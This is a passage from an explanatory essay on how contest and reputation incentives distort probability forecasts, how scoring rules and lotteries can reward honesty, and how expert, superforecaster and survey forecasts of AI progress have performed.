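The contestant who says 100% has a worse expected score throughout, at 0.30 a question against 0.21. That difference shows up in a long contest, but it takes a much longer one to detect someone who adds only five percentage points.

Having more rivals makes it harder for an honest forecaster to win. Suppose an honest contestant forecasts 70% on each of ten questions, while each of twenty rivals guesses at random, saying 100% with probability 0.7 and 0% otherwise. If seven of the ten events happen, the honest contestant's squared errors add up to 2.1, so any rival with two or fewer misses scores better. Each rival has only a 12% chance of doing so, but the chance that at least one will is 92%.

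Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both a proper score and doing better than someone else should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports anything above 90% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

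Even a very small bonus for winning can have this effect. Reporting 91% instead of 80% adds only 0.012 to the first forecaster's expected Brier penalty but raises the chance of winning by sixty percentage points, so a bonus of just over 2% of the largest possible Brier penalty is enough to make the exaggeration worthwhile.

Contestants do submit the forecasts they think will win instead of the ones they believe. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the results of the main US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, and had then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this is bad for the organisers, because the forecasts are no longer honest and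 contestants put effort into predicting each other.

Contests can also reward forecasters for differing from each other rather than for being more certain. In another of their examples, three people know that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest guess wins. If all three say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them moves to 0.49, that person wins whenever the quantity falls below about 0.49, almost half the time. People competing to name the year of an event would have the same incentive. A forecaster who named a year just before everyone else's would win whenever the event came early, even if they privately agreed with the others.

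Lichtendahl and Winkler note that well-calibrated forecasters who exaggerate to win a contest can appear overconfident to anyone who takes their numbers at face value. Overconfident contest entries may therefore result from the contest's incentives rather than poor judgement.

In 2013 Lichtendahl and two co-authors showed that, in a common model where forecasters share some information and hold some privately, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Honest forecasts all include the shared information, so their average gives it too much weight. Competition counteracts this by leading forecasters to rely more on what they alone know. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averaging and can use honest reports.

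### Contests that reward honesty

Organisers could avoid the problem by paying each forecaster by score, but a single large prize attracts more attention and is cheaper to administer. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, ranked people by their total scores and gave the title "superforecaster" to the top 2%. Witkowski and colleagues asked whether a contest with one prize could make honest forecasting the best strategy.

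A forecasting contest for a prize provably can't make the true report better than every false one if the reports and outcomes alone settle who wins. Once everyone else has reported, there are only finitely many ways the prize can go, but a forecaster could report infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do as well as the true one. To prevent this, the organiser has to leave part of the decision to chance.

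Their solution is a lottery in which accuracy affects the odds. It builds on an idea from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of probabilities using competitive scoring rules*, who paid each forecaster according to how their score compared with the average payment to the others. With n forecasters and a proper score that runs from 0 to 1, with higher being better, the lottery gives each forecaster this chance of winning:

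1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

These chances always add up to 1. Forecasters can't affect each other's scores, so they can improve their chance of winning only by improving their own expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, they do that best by reporting what they believe.

The forecaster who believed the event was 80% likely now has no reason to exaggerate. If forecasts are scored as 1 minus the Brier score and the other forecaster still reports 90%, an honest report gives a 48.5% chance of the prize if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. Weighted by the forecaster's own beliefs, the overall chance is 50.5%, compared with 49.9% for reporting 91%.

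But the lottery barely favours the better forecaster. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants would win at most 2% of the time. For contests with many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose running a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%.

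The honest contestant's chance of winning the prize rises slowly, though. A contestant who honestly forecasts 70% has a 54.5% chance of winning each question's lottery against one who exaggerates to 100%, and needs about 660 questions to have a 99% chance of the prize. If the contest added up Brier scores instead, the honest contestant would reach a 99% chance after 50 questions.

Two further proofs apply to any contest. The first shows that if the events are effectively copies of one another, no contest can reliably identify the best forecaster, however many questions it includes. The second shows that, under mild conditions, no contest can both make honesty the best strategy and favour forecasters in order of their expected log scores, because the log score's penalty has no upper limit. Under those conditions, organisers who rank forecasters this way because they prefer the log score's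 treatment of extreme probabilities can't also make honesty the best strategy.

### Judging only the disasters

An audience can reward overstatement without holding a contest, by choosing which outcomes to discuss. Suppose there are three recessions in twenty years. Every year, one economist gives a 90% chance of recession and another gives 15%, the long-run frequency. In the recession years, the first has a Brier score of 0.01 and the second 0.72, where lower is better. Over all twenty years, the first scores 0.69 and the second 0.13. An audience that reviews forecasts only after a recession will think the first economist is far better.

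*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) lists headlines praising economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08, and others blaming weather services for missed storms. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court even sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists and upheld a reduced two-year sentence for the official.

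They also simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and random noise with twice the signal's variance. The "perfect" forecaster saw the signal and made the best possible forecast from it. The "unconditional" forecaster always gave the long-run distribution. The "extremist" also saw the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Lower figures are better in every column.

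| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% | Log penalty, all cases | Log penalty, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. Very high outcomes usually come more from noise than from the signal, so even the perfect forecast falls well short of them. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67 and the extremist's averages 3.17, which is slightly closer. Lerch and colleagues found that this reversal disappears when the signal is strong enough, so it is a danger mainly in fields where prediction is difficult.

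A proper score doesn't reward honest forecasts if the audience chooses which cases to count after seeing the outcomes. Weighting the score by outcome makes it improper, because forecasters then do best by multiplying their honest distribution by the same weight. If the audience counts only disasters, forecasters do best by forecasting as if a disaster were certain. On a yes-or-no question about whether one will happen, that means always saying 100%.

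One remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened, for example by checking every time someone predicted a recession. Another is to use a score that is set in advance to emphasize high values. A weighted version of the CRPS does this by counting only the squared gaps at high thresholds for every outcome, including ordinary ones. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster's penalty under this score was 0.018 and the extremist's was 0.575.

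Even people who care mainly about disasters may not need a special score. When Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores identified the better of two forecasts, scores weighted toward extreme events were generally no better than ordinary ones. They attribute this partly to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which the likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions. The ordinary log score measures that ratio using all the outcomes.

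### What a reputation rewards

Many professional forecasters compete for clients instead of prizes. This can make them too cautious, as Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006).

Suppose everyone expects economic growth of 2%, and one forecaster's private research points to 4%. The forecaster trusts both figures equally, and so expects 3%. If clients assume the forecast is honest, they can work back from 3% to the private finding of 4%, and they will later judge the research by how close 4% was to actual growth. But the forecaster expects growth near 3%, and would look more skilful if clients thought the research had pointed there. Announcing 2.5% would give them that impression.

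Clients who understand this incentive stop taking the number literally. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, forecasts no longer lean towards the shared expectation, but they become imprecise, because clients will believe only a rough indication of what the forecaster knows. Reputation can reward forecasters for staying too close to the shared expectation, but in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of a winner-take-all contest, forecasters move too far from it, because they are then less likely to have to compete with someone who gave a similar forecast.

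An audience might try to avoid both distortions by asking only for calibration, but forecasters can improve their calibration by adding easy forecasts. Someone who gave a 90% chance to ten events, of which seven happened, can then give 90% to twenty events that are nearly certain. If all twenty happen, 27 of the 30 events will have happened, which is perfect calibration.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become almost perfectly calibrated in the long run. This is true even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method chooses the weather each day.

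The forecaster has to randomise. Otherwise the opponent could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time, and the forecasts would be badly calibrated. In Foster's simpler 1999 version, the forecaster uses a fixed list of probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and records how often it rained after each. It can't have rained too rarely after forecasts of 0%, or too often after forecasts of 100%. So the list contains either a probability that matches its record so far, or a neighbouring pair where it has rained too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the higher one.

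In the second case, the forecaster picks one of the pair at random, favouring the one with the smaller accumulated error. The opponent must choose the weather without knowing which number the forecaster will pick. Rain reduces the error if the forecaster picked the higher number, and a dry day reduces it if the forecaster picked the lower one. With the right odds, the expected improvements and setbacks almost cancel, so the errors grow too slowly to matter over many days. The remaining error depends on how finely the list divides the range.

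Calibration alone is therefore no proof of knowledge, whereas a Brier or log score also depends on discrimination.

### How listeners judge confident advisers

Van Zant (2021) observes that advisers have social reasons to say something other than what they believe, but that research on confidence in advice has mostly studied the people who receive the advice. Results from those experiments seem to conflict on whether advisers benefit from overconfidence.

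Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who had estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. An early account of the research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that the advisers judged 24 stocks and that two thirds of participants would rather hire the overconfident one. Students also thought that this adviser knew more and had been right more often, although both had made the same number of correct calls.

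Price and Stone call this a "confidence heuristic", meaning that people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. The design also made overconfidence hard to detect. The two advisers always agreed on whether a stock would rise, but the overconfident one was about 15 percentage points more confident, saying 80% instead of 65%, for example. Both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks, and on each of those the overconfident adviser's number was closer to the outcome. If one adviser had said 75% every time and the other 90%, their Brier scores would have been 0.19 and 0.21, a difference that few people would notice.

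Confidence can make a speaker less credible once listeners learn of an error. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, and Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted uncertainty, but less credible when the witness turned out to be wrong about when a thief had left a room. In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident one until they learned that both had made a mistake about something else that day, and then they favoured the uncertain one.

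The first experiment had only about twelve readers for each version, but later work supports its conclusion. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two more experiments with opposing witnesses that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they see evidence about how well the two match. People may get better at using that evidence as they grow up. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, which reports four experiments, children aged five and six used informants' confidence and accuracy to judge them, but only adults marked down informants whose confidence didn't match their accuracy.

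Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tried to explain why the stock and witness experiments disagreed. Their participants, mostly students, estimated people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, and could win prizes for accuracy. Each received estimates from a fictional adviser. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. On the first five photographs, some advisers were always right, and others were always wrong by at least two ten-pound bands.

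In the first study, 184 participants learned the correct weight after each of the first five photographs. On a five-point scale, they rated accurate advisers at 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if modest. Inaccurate advisers received 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if modest. How far participants moved their estimates towards the advice depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence had no significant effect.

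The second study had 377 participants and varied access to this feedback. Results were similar when the feedback was free. Participants who got no feedback moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards a modest one's, whether or not the adviser was accurate. A third group could pay one lottery ticket to find out how accurate the adviser was on the next photograph. They moved 77% of the way towards confident advisers and 54% towards modest ones. Confidence also made participants less likely to check the adviser's accuracy. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever paid to do so, compared with 53% of those with a modest one.

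Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons why Price and Stone's students still preferred the overconfident adviser after seeing the outcomes. The students didn't have to make their own estimates, apparently earned nothing for accuracy, and saw a much smaller gap in confidence between the advisers. The two advisers also had equally good records, so the experiment didn't test how students would treat a confident adviser who was wrong more often. Sah and colleagues add that feedback is often unavailable outside the laboratory, because the predictions of political candidates and management consultants tend to be vague, conditional and slow to resolve.

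Findings also conflict on whether overconfident people lose standing once others discover their errors. In experiments that Kennedy, Anderson and Moore published in 2013, overconfident people kept their status in a group even after others learned how badly they had performed. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, suspected that these results differed from those of the earlier witness studies because of how people had expressed their confidence. The witnesses had stated it in words, while Kennedy and colleagues' participants had mostly shown it through posture and tone of voice.

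Tenney and colleagues asked 444 online participants to choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task that involved guessing emotions from photographs. Some participants read the candidates' assessments of their own performance in a practice round, and others watched videos in which the candidates differed only in manner. At first, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident candidate. After all the participants learned that both candidates had scored below average, that share fell to 40% among the readers but only to 67% among the viewers. The researchers found the same pattern with female candidates, with a different task, and in a laboratory version with 256 undergraduates, some of whom met the candidates in person.

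Their explanation is that people can more easily deny having been confident if they never said they were. In a further experiment with 462 participants, both candidates claimed after the results that they had never been confident. On a six-point scale, participants rated the confident candidate's believability at 2.33 if he had stated his confidence and 3.63 if he had only shown it. Confident body language counted against a person only when participants could clearly connect it to a claim that proved false.

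Experiments suggest that forecasters can express uncertainty without putting people off, depending on how they phrase it. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a game, and made their own forecasts. In most of the studies, participants then rated the advice. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one result more likely than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception, that people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". In the studies where participants chose between two advisers, most preferred the one who included uncertainty.

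A follow-up by Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people would adopt an adviser's numerical forecast in place of their own. In all but one of its studies, people were more likely to adopt the forecast when the adviser added a confidence interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

These results are compatible with Price and Stone's because the studies made different comparisons. Price and Stone's advisers both gave probabilities, and students preferred the more extreme adviser. Gaertig and Simmons compared advice that acknowledged uncertainty with advice that didn't, and separately varied how confident the adviser seemed. Audiences may therefore rate a forecaster who confidently says "70%" almost as highly as one who claims certainty, but could still prefer a rival who says "85%" with no better evidence.

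## Tournaments and surveys in which forecasters gave numbers

An audience can tell whether a confident adviser has earned its trust only after someone collects many numerical forecasts and scores all of them. Philip Tetlock did this for politics and economics over two decades, and later work has followed his design. Researchers have since run exercises on AI with fewer questions and much shorter records.

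### Tetlock's experts

During the Cold War, Tetlock sat on a committee whose eminent members made authoritative predictions that contradicted each other, and he decided to test such experts. Over 20 years, 284 experts with an average of more than 12 years' experience gave 82,361 probability estimates, according to David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). Dan Gardner and Tetlock put the total at about 28,000 predictions in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The two counts are consistent if most questions had three possible outcomes, each with its own probability.

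In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes a question in which an expert might divide ten points among three outcomes: economic growth below 1.75%, from 1.75% to 3.25%, and above 3.25%. Tetlock scored each expert on calibration and discrimination. He compared the experts with a "chimp" that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, a rule that predicted more of the same, formal statistical models, and a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

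The average expert did slightly better than the chimp, slightly worse than the rule and far worse than the models. The undergraduates did much worse than the experts, which popular accounts of the study seldom mention. Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the design helped the chimp, because Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only plausible answers, so experts could not show that they would reject absurd ones. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The original study did not find the experts equal to chimps, and it had no data on whether forecasting more than five years ahead is futile.

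The experts were seriously overconfident. Epstein reports that about 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and that more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not. The penalty for such errors depends on the scoring rule. Someone who says 0% about events that happen 15% of the time gets an average Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.1275 for someone who says 15%, a difference of only 0.0225 per event. Under the log score, the same 0% forecasts receive an infinite penalty.

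### Hedgehogs, foxes and extreme probabilities

The better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their experience, qualifications or political ideology. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehog" and "fox", names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many smaller things, combine them, and look for reasons they might be wrong. In Gardner and Tetlock's account, hedgehogs said "moreover" where foxes said "however", and were far more likely to call something certain or impossible. Hedgehogs did much worse than random guessing, while foxes did slightly better than random guessing and sometimes slightly better than the extrapolation rule.

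Hedgehogs gave probabilities of 0% and 100% more often than foxes did, so Tetlock also tried giving extra credit for extreme forecasts that came true. No reasonable amount of extra credit made up for the hedgehogs' misses, according to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's 2005 book. This is strong evidence against admiring bold political experts in general. It doesn't show that confidence caused the hedgehogs' poor scores, because they also differed from foxes in what they predicted. Hedgehogs overestimated the chance of change, in a period and a set of questions where things mostly stayed the same.

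Hedgehogs were much more accurate as a group than individually. Collins notes that their average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes'. The hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the fox average beat only about 70% of foxes. Hedgehogs held opposing big ideas, so their largest errors were in different directions and cancelled out. Someone who consults ten confident experts may therefore do quite well, provided the experts' theories really do conflict.

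Foxes, however, tended to give too much probability to detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts about the possible break-up of Canada, then split the question into scenarios involving election results, referendums and economic downturns. The experts' probabilities for these scenarios should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 158%, and 209% among foxes. Foxes could imagine each scenario so well that it came to seem likely. When Tetlock made the experts adjust their numbers to total 100%, the foxes' accuracy fell to about the hedgehogs' level.

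The economist John Cochrane offered another defence of the hedgehogs, which Robin Hanson summarises in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011). Cochrane argued that nobody can do well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock collected, but that hedgehogs excel at conditional ones, such as how much a large stimulus would change economic output. Tetlock's data can't settle whether he is right. Many claims about AI risk are also conditional, since they concern what would happen if someone built a certain kind of system.

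### What experts said after they were wrong

Experts whose forecasts were wrong rarely blamed their theories. LeCompte lists seven defences that Tetlock recorded. Some experts said that an outside shock had upset a sound forecast, or that the event had almost happened. Others said that they were right but early, or that they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a danger was safer than underestimating it. The remaining defences were to blame the test, bad luck or the unpredictability of politics.

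In the book's first chapter, which appears online as Barnes & Noble's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock finds the same defences among supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When the weapons they had predicted were not found, some asked for patience, some thought Iraq had smuggled them into Syria, and some said it had been prudent to overestimate Saddam Hussein.

Any of these defences can be true, so Tetlock rescored the experts with partial credit for near misses. This helped hedgehogs more than foxes, because hedgehogs had more misses, but only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap. Many experts said that their own failed prediction had nearly come true, but almost none excused a rival that way. A score such as the CRPS avoids this double standard because it gives credit for near misses by a formula that everyone accepts beforehand.

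Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have under Bayes' theorem, given the probabilities they had stated. After a failed forecast, foxes moved 59% of the required amount and hedgehogs 19%. After a successful one, foxes moved 60% and hedgehogs 80%. Foxes thus updated too little by about the same amount in both cases, while hedgehogs gave failures much less weight than successes. Both groups, and hedgehogs especially, later remembered giving higher probabilities to what had happened than they had.

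### A low number can be a confident forecast

The main evidence about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters from earlier tournaments or experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the four stages they worked through, which were designed to reward both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

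By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three are scores on the standard language-model tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The last column gives the gap between the groups in bits.

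| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' gain, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.8 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 1.5 |

Neither group expected what happened, but the experts gave it about two and a half times as much probability. On the Olympiad question, the experts scored better by log₂(8.6/2.3), or 1.9 bits. An observer who had trusted the groups equally should favour the experts by 3.7 to 1 after that result alone. The experts' 8.6% was close to the 8% that Paul Christiano gave in his exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

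The superforecasters' 2.3% amounts to odds of 42 to 1 against Olympiad gold by 2025, compared with about 11 to 1 for the experts' number, though it may look cautious because the superforecasters declined to predict something dramatic. If no AI had won gold, they would have outscored the experts by only 0.1 bits. They risked scoring 1.9 bits worse than the experts for that gain, which is worthwhile only if the true chance of a gold medal was below about 5%.

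A forecaster with no strong opinion about the date might have spread the arrival of Olympiad gold evenly over the thirty years from 2023 to 2052. That would have put 10% on the first three years and outscored both groups. A forecast as low as 2.3% requires a positive reason to think that early success is unlikely. The superforecasters may have had good reasons, but their forecast was a confident one, and they owe the same explanation as someone who gave 97.7% to an event that didn't happen.

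### Equal accuracy, and simple rules that did better

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Since the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI, they must have been more accurate on other topics, and climate technology was one of them.

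Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and these climate technologies, but that expectation proved more accurate in AI. Their better AI scores may partly reflect specialists' optimism about their own subject.

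Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule's overall score can't have come from its performance on the AI benchmarks, where results rose far beyond their 2022 levels. A forecaster who leans towards the status quo can have an excellent record on a broad set of questions and still be badly wrong about the few that concern a fast-moving technology.

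The median of the participants' answers was more accurate than the typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend. Members of the educated public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them near the third percentile.

Taking the median corrects errors that point in different directions, as the hedgehogs' did, but it couldn't correct the tournament's forecasts of AI progress because almost everyone erred in the same direction.

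### Too fast or too slow

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had already found the same tendency in a forecasting contest that ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests including MATH, where the results fell in "the far right tail" of their forecasts. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind were furthest off, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

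A more recent survey drew on people who already expected rapid progress. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 answered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Most respondents had some AI experience, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Participants could add an 80% interval, a range that should contain the true answer 80% of the time.

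| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
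| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast was too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and nearly exact on two. The overall median for FrontierMath makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before that announcement was well below the eventual score, and the median of the later ones was too high.

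Some forecasters predicted Cybench scores that were too low because they expected companies to avoid publishing high ones, since proof that a model could attack computer systems would bring scrutiny. Those who predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified expected scores to approach the maximum quickly, as they often do once models start making progress on a benchmark.

Outside the benchmarks, respondents predicted too little revenue and too much public concern. Their median revenue forecast was barely half the actual figure, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The companies' true annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents also predicted more than three times as much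 public concern as there was.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in four areas. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. On weapons, respondents doubted that models could invent new threats, but the criterion also covered helping people with only basic training to create a known kind of threat. The fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

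Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made similar errors. In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had been too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and that her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was much too low. She noted that these errors run opposite to the common belief that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate practical use.

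Cotra then named ten tasks for 2026. She was about 80% sure that AI would be able to do five of them by the end of the year, and gave the five harder ones about a 20% chance each. In August she scored her forecasts early, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task given about 80% | Status on 13 August | Task given about 20% | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
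| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a festival-standard short film | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as admired examples | Not done |
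| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, somewhat ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in logistics and video. By early March, her median forecast for another measure, the length of software task that AI completes half the time, looked too low.

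Scoring the list in August makes AI progress look faster than she forecast, because a task can be completed early but cannot count as failed until 31 December. Her final average Brier score would be 0.22 if AI managed nothing more after August and the mathematics paper counted as done, or 0.10 if AI also completed the party and the four-minute video. If her probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the expected score would be 0.16.

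AI agents had proved or disproved more than a dozen open mathematical claims by August, but several people told Cotra that AI could not yet explain such results well enough to write the paper that the forecast called for. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, and felt that AI had met the forecast "in spirit". Her average score would differ by 0.06 depending on whether the forecast was judged to have come true, more than the 0.04 that an 80% forecast receives when it comes true.

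Whether forecasts were too high or too low therefore depends on the question. Forecasts of benchmark scores several years ahead have mostly been too low. One-year forecasts by people who follow AI closely have erred in both directions. Recent forecasts most clearly underestimated revenue and progress in mathematics and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

### How many separate tests these are

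Adding up the experts' gains on the tournament's four AI outcomes gives 6.0 bits, which would favour them over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. That sum assumes the outcomes are independent, but results on related benchmarks are not. Suppose instead that both groups thought any AI able to win Olympiad gold would certainly reach the three benchmark scores. The probability of all four outcomes would then equal the probability of the gold medal, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the evidence would be 1.9 bits, or 3.7 to 1. The 65 to 1 figure is surely too high, but the true one depends on conditional probabilities that nobody collected.

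The survey's five benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI finds that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld tend to rise with scores on the other three, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying ability.

The intervals are dependent in a different way, because everyone who forecast a given quantity was scored against the same outcome. Across all seven questions in the table, people gave 906 usable intervals, and about 77% contained the outcome. That is close to the 80% expected of calibrated forecasters, but there were only seven outcomes. When revenue grew 4.8 times, dozens of people missed together. The 58% success rate on revenue shows that many people were too confident about that quantity, but it is weak evidence of how often their intervals would succeed on new questions. Only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3%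 after publication, so the success rate for that question may be overstated.

Metaculus staff analysed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found that the crowd's median forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207. A critic had called the crowd's performance "near chance", based on a smaller sample on which it scored 0.237. The staff replied that always saying 50% would score 0.25 and that random numbers would average 0.33. They also simulated outcomes assuming the crowd was perfectly calibrated, and it still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

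A coin toss is an undemanding opponent, however. If only 30% of the questions had resolved "yes", the crowd would have done hardly better than someone who repeated that base rate every time, as Anna did with rain. The simulation also assumed that each question resolved independently. If the scores on every pair of n questions have a correlation of r, their average is as noisy as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

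independent questions. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 64 questions are worth about nine.

The crowd did better on 88 questions about quantities and dates. Metaculus rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1. On that scale the crowd's CRPS was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the range. Metaculus staff ran simulations and found this advantage too large to be due to luck.

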